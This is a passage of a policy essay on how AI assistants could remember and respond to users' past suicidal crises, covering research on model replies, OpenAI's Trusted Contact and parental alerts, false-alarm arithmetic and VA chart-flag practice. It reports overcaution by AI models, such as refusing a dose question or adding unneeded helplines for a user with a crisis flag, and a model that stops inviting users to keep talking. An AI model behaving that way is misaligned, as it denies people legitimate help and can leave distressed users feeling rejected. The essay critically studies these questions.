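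It is good for models to refuse more harmful tasks, but Opus 4.5 already refused nearly all of them, so the main effect for its users was less help with legitimate work. The harmless tasks were counterparts of malicious ones, so models may be more wary of them than of ordinary requests. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

A label can also reduce refusals. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly small models on real social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with or without a label describing what the post contained. On posts from a Reddit support forum, the two models that refused most often did so less with the label. But the share of replies with at least one fault, such as inattention or wrong information, rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

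Giving the models a protocol developed with clinicians worked much better than giving them the label alone. Faults fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and adding the label to the protocol made little further difference. A language model graded the replies against a rubric from the same research group, so the gain partly reflects agreement with the group's own standard, but the contrast is still large. A "suicide risk" flag alone doesn't specify how a reply should change, and different models change their replies in different ways.

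### A model that stops inviting the user to talk

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested how a model's replies change as disclosures build up. In July 2025, 43 US clinicians and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, including hopelessness, past suicidal thoughts and an earlier attempt. The clinicians then rated the model's 829 replies.

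Only 14% of the replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and invitations became rarer as the conversation continued. When a client disclosed past self-harm in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of what it was when the same disclosure came in the first message. The model also became more likely to name the risk over those seven messages. Nearly every reply expressed sympathy and urged the client to seek help, so a reply could sound kind and still end the conversation. Judd and colleagues worry that a user would feel rejected.

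The model also often failed to acknowledge past suicidal thoughts, the sort of fact a crisis memory holds. When the first message mentioned them, the model named the risk only 27% of the time, compared with 85% for past self-harm.

The study tested only single chats, but the same withdrawal could follow a user into a new chat, because memory adds earlier disclosures to what the model reads, much as earlier messages do. OLMo-2-32b is also an old model. In one of Liao and colleagues' simulated conversations, with a teenage girl who had suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both recognised the danger in their first reply, and Claude asked directly about safety. But a good first reply doesn't show that a model will keep inviting the user to talk. Later in the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested distractions without acknowledging the danger.

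### One user, three requests

Suppose a user tells an assistant about suicidal thoughts on 4 September and returns three months later. The assistant might have no memory of the conversation, a flag reading "suicide risk", or a note such as "On 4 September the user said they had been thinking about suicide. They had no plan and intended to call their sister." The table shows what would probably happen in each case.

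| Request in December | No memory | Blunt flag | Dated note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a CV | Help with the CV | Help, perhaps with an unneeded helpline or a guarded tone | Help with the CV |
| The maximum dose of a common painkiller | The limit on the label and the usual cautions | Perhaps a refusal, or only a helpline | The limit on the label, and a question about how the user is |
| "I feel like I did then" | A question about what "then" means | A crisis response that lacks the history | A direct question about suicidal thoughts now |

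The assistant doesn't need the memory to help with the CV, and the best answer is the one it would give a stranger. The note might be useful if the user asks how to explain a gap in employment that autumn. Even then, the assistant can ask how much the user wants to tell an employer without mentioning September. Guo and colleagues distinguish four ways to handle a memory: ignore it, let it shape the answer silently, mention it, or ask permission first. They point out that a request for permission must not reveal the memory, because the request itself could be an unwanted reminder.

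A remembered crisis can change the meaning of an ordinary question, such as one about the dose limit for a painkiller. The limit is printed on the packet to keep people safe, and refusing to repeat it would leave someone with a headache less safe. An assistant with the dated note about the crisis should still give the limit, then ask what the pain is like and how the user has been since they last talked about feeling low. If the reply suggests that the user is in danger, the assistant should stop discussing doses and ask directly about suicide. ChatGPT's safety summaries are meant for requests like this.

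The note helps most with the last request. Without it, the user would have to describe the worst day of the autumn again. But the assistant should use the note only to understand what "then" refers to. It should not assume that the user still has no plan, and it should ask whether calling their sister helped before suggesting it again.

### Present signals as the trigger

These answers follow the rule that something in the present conversation must trigger a change, and memory only affects how the assistant interprets it. Memory determines the starting odds that the user is in danger, and the message determines the likelihood ratio that multiplies them. Suppose 0.1% of users with no known crisis are suicidal on a given day, compared with 2% of users who disclosed a crisis three months ago. If suicidal people ask about painkiller doses three times as often as others, the question raises the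 chance to 0.3% for the first group and about 6% for the second. These numbers are invented, but they explain the answer in the table. A 6% chance is high enough to justify a kind question but not a refusal, which would fail the 94% of users who are not suicidal.

The best argument against the rule comes from the same numbers. A CV request has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the risk for a user with a known crisis stays at 2%. That is more than six times the risk for a stranger who asks about painkillers. If a 2% risk justifies asking how someone is, it does so even when the user has written about a CV. VHA reasons this way when it phones veterans because of a score, whether or not they have said anything that week. Clinical experience strengthens the argument, because risk remains raised after a crisis and the safety plans that reduced suicidal behaviour usually came with follow-up calls.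 Follow-up was also among the things Gemma most often left out.

A remembered crisis should not be enough by itself to trigger a question about the user's safety, because it stays in memory from chat to chat. The assistant could ask the question when the user wants a recipe, then a translation, then a CV, until the user learns to ignore it, much as clinicians ignore repeated alerts. The assistant could ask only once, but there is little evidence that an unprompted message helps. The online outreach that Simon, Shortreed and colleagues tested did not reduce self-harm, and the follow-up calls that seemed to help came from clinicians who had made a plan with the patient.

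The rule also depends on the assistant noticing weak signals, and models are worse at this than at recognising explicit statements. Memory should help, but it can also make an assistant too quick to see danger. Gemma often kept giving anxious users short-term calming advice when they were ready for more.

### The user who has learnt to hide it

The hardest case is someone who once told an assistant about suicidal thoughts, got a list of helplines in reply and decided never to mention the subject again. Many patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, and some presumably learn to hide them from software too.

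Often the user will still show some distress. They might write in December that everything is fine now, but mention in passing that they have stopped sleeping and dropped out of a course. An assistant with no memory would see these as ordinary troubles, but together with the September note they are reason enough to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. The rule works in this case because the assistant remembers the crisis.

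Min and colleagues included simulated users who claimed to be fine but showed signs of lingering distress. The assistant's advice to them was well timed in 89.4% of cases, the best result for any group that returned to the crisis. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the score covers only advice the assistant gave, so an assistant that believed the user and offered none would not be penalized. The users also began by mentioning the earlier crisis, which someone trying to hide it would avoid.

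The rule fails when the user shows no distress. The user gets good help with the CV and leaves, whereas an assistant that treated the September note as a trigger would at least have checked in. It is hard to know how often users would answer honestly. Some people report suicidal thoughts in an app and then deny them to a person on the phone, which favours having the assistant ask. But an unexpected question also reveals that the assistant has kept the disclosure, and a user who fears the consequences may become more careful about what they write. Min and colleagues leave open whether such check-ins would prevent relapses or be unwanted reminders.

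The assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by asking the user in September, once the immediate danger had passed, whether they would like it to bring the subject up next time. If they agree, the assistant can reasonably raise the subject because it remembers the crisis, since the user chose the reminder and will know why it appears. Guo and colleagues found support for asking permission, but from only one user, who wanted an assistant to ask before it used what it remembered.

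A user who is already determined to hide their distress will probably say no, and the rule will then miss them whenever they give nothing away. To catch them, the assistant would also have to question everyone who had recovered, since a request for help with a CV looks the same from either user. The assistant would have had a better chance of reaching this user in the September conversation if it had asked a question and kept listening instead of replying with a list of helplines.

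## When should someone outside the conversation be told?

An assistant can ask how someone is and suggest a helpline, but it can't visit them or stay with them overnight. A friend or relative who knows about the crisis can do both. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, a feature that lets adult ChatGPT users name someone the company may tell.

### How Trusted Contact works

The feature does nothing until the user sets it up by naming one adult in ChatGPT's settings and entering that person's email address and, optionally, phone number. OpenAI then sends the person an invitation that explains the role and includes the user's name and email address. The invitation expires if the person doesn't accept it within a week.

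Once the contact has accepted, a conversation about suicide can lead OpenAI to message them, but its automated systems first have to flag the conversation as a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach the contact first. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, human reviewers get the conversation only if the user has received this notice.

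The reviewers are a small, specially trained team, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or ChatGPT. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes a message in two parts. The first says only that the user may be having a difficult time and asks the contact to check in. The contact can then open the second part, which explains that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, but the contact never sees the chat.

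OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, listen, help the person find more support, and call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. The advice to ask directly fits the clinical evidence, but the contact receives very little information and none of the user's words, which makes it hard to tell a passing suicidal thought from a plan for that night.

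The notice before the review gives users a chance to tell the contact in their own words. It may also lead someone who doesn't want help to stop writing or remove the contact. OpenAI's help pages don't explain whether removing the contact stops a review that has already begun.

Many users may not know the feature exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter, an editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention it, and it didn't come up when a colleague opened a new account. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. In September the feature did not work in voice mode. ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, but it can't help until the contact accepts the invitation.

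Psychologists told NPR that letting people choose a contact in advance would suit some better than others. Ursula Whiteside runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts, and members had asked to be able to make that choice while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman doubted that people who have never told anyone would sign up, because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

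### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental alerts, the older feature, in September 2025 for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and has since extended them to cover disordered eating. The table below compares the two features. Its information on parental alerts comes from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
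| Who it covers | Adults | Teenagers with a linked account |
| How it starts | User invites, contact accepts | Parent or teenager invites, the other accepts |
| What can trigger a message | Talk of suicide | Self-harm, disordered eating, or loss of the account over violence |
| Human review first | Always | For self-harm and disordered eating |
| Warning to the user before review | Yes | None described |
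| Chat text shared | No | No |
| How it ends | Either person withdraws | Either person unlinks, or the teenager turns 18 |

ChatGPT's alerts to parents are on by default once the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alerts would be false, and thought this better than staying silent. The alerts stop when ChatGPT identifies a linked teenager as 18, so a teenager could lose this protection during a crisis and would have to set up Trusted Contact separately.

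The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts in 2026 with more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Its testers, posing as teenagers, talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for an hour, but no alert arrived. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the institute received four alerts in its wider testing, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute thinks this means alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a disclosure is.

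OpenAI's simpler explanation, reported in Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), is that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. That would fit the pattern, since the older accounts had been active for weeks. But in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's head, Tom Siegel, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alert. The delay can't explain those failures, though there are too few of them to estimate a miss rate.

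Even if OpenAI is right about the rest, a parent who links the accounts on a bad evening may get no alert that night. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that OpenAI has not published how often the alerts fail or how long they take to arrive. The test didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI missed these cases because it was trying to limit false alarms.

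Other companies tell outsiders less, or about different things. Meta alerts parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for self-harm on Instagram, according to a copy of a Verge report. A search is weaker evidence than a disclosure, although repeated searches are stronger evidence than one. Anthropic's crisis banner in Claude shows the user where to find help but doesn't contact anyone.

### Does OpenAI call the police?

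In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them.

OpenAI soon announced an exception for teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the user's parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. When OpenAI launched the parental alerts less than two weeks later, it was still working out when and how to contact the authorities.

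The policy seems to have remained in place for adults until at least spring 2026. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes notifying the police when someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, it describes helplines, advice to seek emergency help, alerts to parents and the upcoming Trusted Contact feature. It does not repeat or withdraw the 2025 statement. The privacy terms for Trusted Contact allow OpenAI to share information related to the feature with authorities when the law requires it or safety makes it necessary. That wording could cover police referrals, but it is not evidence that OpenAI makes them.

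The police may still get involved, because a contact who gets an alarming message at midnight and can't reach the user may well call them. OpenAI advises contacts to do so if the danger seems immediate. The contact making that decision has the advantage of knowing the user but hasn't read the conversation.

### The false alarm arithmetic

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. It warned that the estimate could change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when something is so rare. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, that would mean more than 1.5 million people a week with such signs.

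OpenAI has not published the sensitivity or specificity of its detector. The table shows results for three possible values of specificity, assuming that the detector flags 95% of the 1.2 million and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works 35 hours a week.

| Assumed specificity | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rightly flagged each week | 1.14 million | 1.14 million | 1.14 million |
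| People wrongly flagged | 7.99 million | 0.80 million | 0.08 million |
| All flags | 9.13 million | 1.94 million | 1.22 million |
| PPV | 12% | 59% | 93% |
| Reviewers needed | 21,700 | 4,600 | 2,900 |

Improving the detector's specificity soon stops saving much review work, because even a detector with no false alarms would require about 2,700 reviewers for the 1.14 million people it correctly flagged.

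Trusted Contact needs far fewer reviewers, because it can notify contacts only for users who have enrolled. Suppose 1% of users enrol and they resemble everyone else. At 99% specificity, OpenAI would need about 217 people to review about 91,000 flags a week. About 45 of them would have to be working at any moment to meet its one-hour target. At 99.9% specificity, 46 reviewers would be enough in total.

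A reviewer can stop a false alarm from reaching the contact, but by then the user would already have been told that OpenAI might notify that person. Of the 91,000 people who got this notice, about 80,000 would have shown no explicit sign of planning or intent. Some of them would have been writing fiction or worrying about a friend. They would learn that a stranger was about to read the conversation, and some might write less openly afterwards.

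Another advantage of asking people to sign up is that many may do so because they have had a crisis before, which would raise the base rate. If it were 1.5% instead of 0.15%, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 59% even at 99% specificity, the same improvement as cutting false alarms tenfold.

Reviewers would also make mistakes. If they forwarded 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, about 72% of the messages to contacts would concern real cases at 99% specificity and the original base rate. At 99.9% specificity, 96% would. The reviewers' rates are assumptions too, and five minutes may not be enough to tell a real confession from fiction. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. Judging replies is a different task from judging a user's danger, but the result suggests that trained reviewers won't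 always agree about danger either.

A flag counts as "right" here if the person expressed planning or intent, whether or not they would have attempted suicide. Most would not have, and the reason for telling someone else has to be the danger the person is in now.

### What happened when others raised the alarm

Crisis lines have long sent help to people who didn't agree to it. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould et al., 2016) examined 491 calls in which US counsellors judged that the caller was at imminent risk. Even then, counsellors got callers to cooperate in keeping themselves safe in 76% of the calls. In 25%, they sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. The figures come from the counsellors' own reports and don't show whether sending help saved or harmed the callers who had refused it.

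People who call a crisis line are at real risk of suicide, but it is hard to predict which of them will die. Hannemann, Katz and colleagues followed 158,927 VHA patients who had called between 2010 and 2015 in *Suicide mortality and related behavior following calls to the Veterans Crisis Line*. In the first month, callers died by suicide at a yearly rate of 797 per 100,000, compared with 298 over the full year, so help matters most in the first weeks. But the first-month rate amounts to about 66 deaths per 100,000 callers that month, or one in 1,500, which is not far above the rate for veterans on REACH VET's list. Responders rated only 5.9% of callers as high risk. A call to a crisis line is therefore poor grounds for sending the police to someone's home, and telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is no better.

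Samaritans Radar shows what can happen when an app sends alerts about people without their consent. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis line, launched this Twitter app in October 2014. People who signed up got an email when someone they followed posted a phrase such as "help me" or "hate myself". The people who wrote the posts had not agreed to this and didn't know who was receiving alerts about them. Critics objected that the app could tell a stalker or bully when someone was at their weakest. The posts were already public, so the objection was mainly to who would be told and when. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it for good. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids this problem because users choose who gets alerts about them.

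Facebook went further and involved the emergency services. In 2017 it began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested suicidal intent. Staff reviewed these and could ask local responders to visit. A year later Mark Zuckerberg said that responders had reached about 3,500 people. Facebook didn't publish how many of them had been in danger, how many visits were false alarms or what happened afterwards, so we can't tell from this number whether the visits helped. The New York Times article *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (Singer, 2018) describes a woman in Ohio who told the police officer at her door that she was not suicidal. The officer told her to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody. She may have been hiding her thoughts, as many people do, or Facebook may have been wrong, and the officer had no good way to find out which.

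Some figures on false alarms come from schools. Many US districts use software that scans pupils' messages and documents for signs of self-harm or violence. For the Associated Press's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms*, Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the monitoring company Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. Gaggle has people check alerts before schools get them, so these false alarms had already passed human review. The figures cover every kind of alert, so the false alarm rate for suicide alerts alone could be higher or lower.

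In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital admissions, according to the same report. Nobody can say how many of the admissions were justified without knowing how those pupils fared. In RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, Ayer and colleagues (2023) heard from school staff who believed the software had helped them find pupils in danger, but found little research on whether it prevents suicide or how accurate it is.

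All these programmes published more about how often they acted than about what their actions achieved. That is a reason for OpenAI to count outcomes from the start. It doesn't prove that telling someone is useless, because a parent who learns in time may prevent a death, and that wouldn't show up in the statistics.

### Consent, and a contact who is part of the danger

Consent given in advance resolves most of the privacy objection, because the user, while well, chooses a contact who is likely to help and who has agreed to the role. It resolves less as time passes. For example, a user who named a partner in May may be in crisis in December over their break-up.

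When a user removes a trusted contact, OpenAI notifies that person, according to *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. Someone leaving a controlling partner might put off removing them for that reason. Even correcting a phone number means removing the contact and inviting them again, and the feature is inactive until they accept. OpenAI could let users remove a contact silently, let them name a second person, and ask every few months whether the choice is still right. Silent removal might leave a friend wrongly believing that they would still hear of a crisis, but that seems a smaller harm than warning an abuser.

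Teenagers have less choice, because each can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and the parent is told if the teenager unlinks the accounts. OpenAI has not explained what it would do if the parent were the danger (Tech Edition, 2025). A reviewer who reads that a teenager is suicidal because of violence at home should not send the usual alert to that home. The reviewer needs another route, such as a child protection service, but OpenAI does not describe one.

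ChatGPT already warns adults before a review, and it could also ask then whether telling the contact would be safe. Some users would answer no because the contact is dangerous, and others because they want to be left alone. So users could choose, when setting up the feature, whether a later "no" should count. Someone who knows that they refuse help in a crisis might want OpenAI to ignore it, while someone with an unpredictable partner would want it to count.

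The best argument against all this caution is the harm that silence can do. In a New York Times essay in August 2025, Laura Reiley wrote that her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, told her parents she was suicidal about two months before she died. Sophie had told ChatGPT earlier, and a message to her mother or her best friend then might have changed what happened. But that argument supports persuading far more people to enrol, for instance by offering Trusted Contact to every new user, as Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins recommended to NPR. It gives much weaker support to choosing a contact for someone who hasn't named one. OpenAI would have to guess from the chats who was safe to tell, and people who learned that this could happen might stop confiding in ChatGPT.

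### A ladder of steps

More intrusive steps should require stronger evidence. Under the net benefit rule, a step is worth taking when the chance that the alarm is true is above *w*/(1 + *w*), where *w* is again the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a true one. The weights in the table are invented, and readers may prefer others.

| Step | What should trigger it | Assumed *w* | Chance needed |
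|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicidal thoughts | A present sign of distress, even an ambiguous one | 0.01 | 1% |
| Offer a helpline and help the user write to a friend | The user states or confirms suicidal thoughts | 0.05 | 5% |
| Send the conversation to a human reviewer and tell the user | Explicit signs of a plan or intent | 0.1 | 9% |
| Tell the contact the user chose | A reviewer agrees that the danger is serious and current | 0.25 | 20% |
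| Send emergency services without consent | An attempt is under way or about to begin, and nobody can reach the person another way | 1 | 50% |

The assumed detector's PPV of 12% is enough to justify a human review but not a message to the contact. Review raises the PPV to 72%, which is enough for the message but not for sending an ambulance or the police. That last step requires a 50% chance that the person is at high risk, which is much rarer than explicit intent. Responders judged 5.9% of callers to the veterans' line to be at high risk. If the same share of correctly flagged people were at high risk, only about 4% of the reviewed flags would qualify. A reviewer would therefore need specific evidence, such as a statement that the person has already begun an attempt.

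The weight for the last step is the most open to dispute. A police visit can end in a forced admission or an injury, and it may teach the person never to mention suicide again, but anyone who thinks visits are usually harmless will want a threshold lower than 50%. OpenAI may also not know where the user is, while a crisis counsellor can ask and keep talking until help arrives. So OpenAI's policy of leaving the police out of self-harm cases is sensible as a general rule, but too rigid if it covers someone who reports an attempt in progress and gives an address.

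The lower steps don't require enrolment, and most users will never go beyond them. Helping someone write to a friend has much of the benefit of Trusted Contact, and the user decides what to say and to whom. In 2025 OpenAI was considering one-click messages and calls to saved contacts, with suggested wording. But the first steps are unreliable. Fowler reports that where clinicians thought a teenager needed a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before its teen mode launched and 23% after. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data show an increase over the period in hotline resources appearing to users under 18. Both could be right if hotlines now appear more often in conversations where they aren't needed.

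Speed matters as well as evidence. An hour-long review is fast for a message to a friend but far too slow when a suicide attempt is in progress. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. During a review, the assistant should keep talking to the user and urge them to call for help themselves.

A remembered crisis should have little influence on the upper steps. It can help a reviewer understand an unclear message, and it is a good reason to ask a question sooner. It should never lead to a message to a contact when the user has shown no sign of danger that day, because the contact could be hearing about a crisis from months ago. An assistant also shouldn't wait for a history to build up before alerting someone. If the Youth AI Safety Institute is right that parents got alerts only after weeks of sensitive conversations, the system would miss a teenager who clearly discloses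 a plan in their first chat.

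## How long should a crisis stay on record, and who should see it?

A hospital that warns its staff about a patient's suicidal crisis has to decide when to remove the warning. VHA has made that decision since 2008, when its facilities began flagging patients' charts for high suicide risk. The flag stays visible at every VA facility until someone removes it.

### The life of a VA chart flag

A clinician worried about a veteran refers the case to the facility's suicide prevention coordinator, who decides whether to place the flag. *Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* (Hein, Peltzman and colleagues, 2021) lists the main grounds: a verified recent attempt, current serious suicidal thoughts, or warning signs such as threats of self-harm. A directive that VA (2024) dates to November 2023 also requires that staff need the information from the first moment of contact.

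Of the 47,015 veterans who got a new flag between 2014 and 2016, 39.5% had a recorded suicide attempt in the 30 days before it and 40.1% had a psychiatric admission. Since 15.9% had both, about 64% had at least one. Most flags therefore record a crisis that has already happened, as an AI assistant's memory of a crisis does.

Once a facility flags a veteran, staff must complete a safety plan with the veteran within seven days, offer at least four mental health visits within 30 days, and review the flag 80 to 100 days after placing it, according to GAO. The veteran can decline the care. VA also measures whether flagged veterans have a mental health visit in the second month and another in the third, according to *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*.

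Veterans get more mental health care after they are flagged. In *Medical Records Flag for Suicide Risk*, Berg, Malte and colleagues (2018) followed 8,738 flagged veterans with substance use disorders. They averaged 5.9 mental health visits in the three months before the flag and 12.6 in the three months after, and 62% met VA's targets for visits. Emergency visits fell by 45%, but some of the drop would have happened anyway, because staff place flags when patients are at their worst. The study had no comparison group and no data on later suicide attempts.

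Reviews were less reliable. Hein and colleagues checked the status of each new flag after 100 days, by which time a review was due. Staff had renewed 54% of the flags and removed 4%, and 1% of the veterans had died. The other 41% had no recorded decision. The average flag lasted 185 days. VA has since made timely review a performance measure, but reviews take staff time. In April 2022 VHA had 345 suicide prevention coordinators, while its staffing model recommended 504.

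Before removing a flag, the coordinator must consult the veteran's clinicians and document that the risk has fallen. VA (2021) introduced a standard template for this note, with fields for whether the veteran has a plan or intent, has recently harmed themselves, has access to lethal means, can stay safe and is engaged in care. These all describe the veteran's present state, so time alone is not enough to justify removal. A veteran can also ask for removal. *Managing Risk and Care* reports that, according to VA officials, the department has no central data on how often staff remove flags of any kind, although Hein and colleagues had counted 41,251 removals of the suicide flag from VA's own records.

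### Who gets a flag

Chart flags and REACH VET mostly identify different people. GAO found that of the 98,814 veterans REACH VET listed between February 2017 and June 2021, 29,364 (30%) also had a chart flag during that period, including 5,438 who were flagged only after the model had listed them. A coordinator adds a flag in response to what a veteran has just said or done, whereas the model uses years of diagnoses and visits. The two groups are still at similar risk, since about 0.67% of newly flagged veterans died by suicide within a year, close to the 0.65% estimated from REACH VET's monthly figure.

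Among 474,946 veterans with substance use disorders, Black men were less likely than White men to get a flag. Their odds were 0.61 times those of White men (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.68), after adjustment for diagnoses, past attempts and use of care. For Black women the odds ratio was 0.85, which could be due to chance (0.69 to 1.04). These figures come from Berg et al.'s *Online Supplemental Table 1*.

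Black men's lower odds of a flag could mean that staff are overlooking some of them in crisis, or that fewer of them meet the criteria. Across all VHA patients, Hein and colleagues found that Black veterans died by suicide at about 0.3 times the rate of White veterans, after adjusting for age, sex and flags. That gap is wider than the gap in flags, so the lower odds of a flag are not by themselves evidence of neglect. But staff place flags after attempts and disclosures, which may not follow the same pattern as deaths. VA could settle the question by comparing how often Black and White veterans who give the same screening answers get a flag.

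### Risk after placement and after removal

Hein and colleagues report suicide rates from the day of placement or removal up to various points in the following year. Subtracting the earlier deaths and time at risk from the later ones gives approximate rates for each period:

| Time since placement or removal | Deaths after placement | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Deaths after removal | Yearly rate per 100,000 |
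|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 82 | 2,058 | 21 | 600 |
| Month 2 | 37 | about 960 | 17 | about 500 |
| Months 3–6 | 81 | about 530 | 55 | about 410 |
| Months 7–12 | 116 | about 500 | 73 | about 360 |
| Whole year | 316 | 682 | 166 | 408 |

In the year after their suicide risk flags were removed, veterans died by suicide at about 12 times the rate of patients without flags, after adjustment for age, sex and race (hazard ratio 12.43, 95% confidence interval 10.57 to 14.63). In the year after flags were placed, the ratio was 21.

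The comparison with ordinary patients doesn't establish that removing flags is dangerous, because most of those patients had no recent crisis. Many of the flagged veterans had attempted suicide within the past year or so, and their risk would be high with or without a flag. To learn whether removal does harm, researchers would have to compare veterans who lost their flags with similar veterans who kept them. VHA could do this by randomly extending some flags when coordinators are undecided.

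Staff are supposed to remove flags only from people who have improved, so the lower rate after removal isn't evidence that removal is safe, either. The rate also leaves out veterans who got worse and were flagged again, because Hein and colleagues counted only those whose flags stayed off.

Permanent flags would have drawbacks too. About one in 250 veterans died by suicide in the year after flag removal, so permanent flags would also stay on the records of the other 249, with whatever stigma they carry. VHA placed about 15,700 new flags a year. At 185 days each, about 8,000 would be active at any time, but if none were ever removed, more than 150,000 would accumulate in ten years. Clinicians would see the warning far more often and could no longer tell from it whether the crisis was last week or nine years ago.

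### Letters after the flag comes off

VHA compromises by removing the flag but keeping in touch. Since 2020, its policy has been to send veterans short, friendly notes by post for a year after removal. The idea comes from the psychiatrist Jerome Motto, who wrote to discharged psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that in a randomised trial, fewer of the patients who got letters died by suicide, but it describes later results as mixed.

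Larger VA programmes have not had the same success. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports no evidence of fewer suicide attempts among veterans who had contacted the crisis line, though the letters were associated with more use of VHA care. MDedge's *What Effect Can Caring Message Intervention Have* describes a similar pattern among 186,514 callers. One possible reason is that the letters came from strangers, whereas the messages in earlier trials came from someone the patient knew.

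The trial most relevant to removing flags has finished but has no posted results. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Evaluation of a centralized caring letters suicide prevention intervention* (2023), lists 14,283 enrolled veterans whose flags had been removed. Many facilities had not started sending letters despite the policy to do so, so VA set up a national team to send each veteran eight cards over a year. VA randomly chose half its sites to switch to the national team in June 2023 and the rest by the end of January 2024.

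The randomised comparison is therefore between two ways of delivering letters. To compare letters with no letters, the researchers will use veterans whose flags were removed before the 2020 policy, so any other change in VHA care since then could affect the result. Attempts and deaths are secondary outcomes.

### How long should an assistant keep a crisis?

The VA death rates are a rough guide to how quickly suicide risk falls after a crisis. Among flagged veterans, the suicide rate halved between the first and second months after the flag was placed, then levelled off at about 15 times the rate for ordinary VHA patients. Most chatbot users who mention suicide have not recently attempted it or left a psychiatric ward, so their risk should be much lower than that of flagged veterans and may fall at a different pace.

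An operator could handle a crisis memory in four ways:

| Policy | Main advantage | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage | The user never has to explain again | Treats an old crisis like a new one, and leaves more to leak |
| Fixed expiry | Simple, and users can know the date | Deletes the note on the same day for someone who has recovered and someone who hasn't |
| Decay with review | Old crises count for less | Needs the right rate of decay and someone to do the review |
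| Deletion by the user | Respects the user's wishes | Fails if users don't know the note exists, or if someone else controls the account |

How well fixed expiry works depends on the date chosen. If an assistant kept notes for 90 days, it would delete a 4 September note on 3 December. A user who wrote "I feel like I did then" the next day would have to describe the crisis again.

Decay seems more sensible, but the weight given to a crisis should fall quickly at first and then level off well above zero. The veterans' suicide rate halved between months one and two, but halving the weight every month would reduce it too fast. Starting from 2,058, six halvings give a rate of 32 by month seven, which is about the rate for VHA patients without flags. The real rate was still about 500.

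This review is even harder for an AI company. VHA's coordinators consult clinicians who know the veteran, and two in five new flags still had no recorded decision after 100 days. No company could do this by hand for a million or more people a week. A model could reread the note, but it would have no new information on which to base a decision. The user knows most about whether the crisis is over, but asking would remind them of it.

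A reasonable default would combine parts of all these policies. For the first 90 days, fairly weak signs of distress would be enough for the assistant to consult the note. After that it would need clearer signs, and after a year the software would delete the note unless the user had asked to keep it. Users could read, correct or delete the note at any time. The 90 days come from VHA's review and the year from its letters, and nobody has tested either period for software. The one-year limit is a compromise, because risk is still above normal at that point.

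Users should be able to delete the note, because a user who can't has a good reason never to confide in the assistant again, and then there would be nothing to remember. The best objection is that some people planning suicide will delete the note to avoid questions. But an assistant doesn't need the note to respond when someone says they are in danger now.

Deleting the record of a crisis has to remove every copy, including any in logs that only the operator can see. Google and Anthropic can keep some of those logs for years, so a user could delete a crisis from an assistant's memory while the company still had a record of it.

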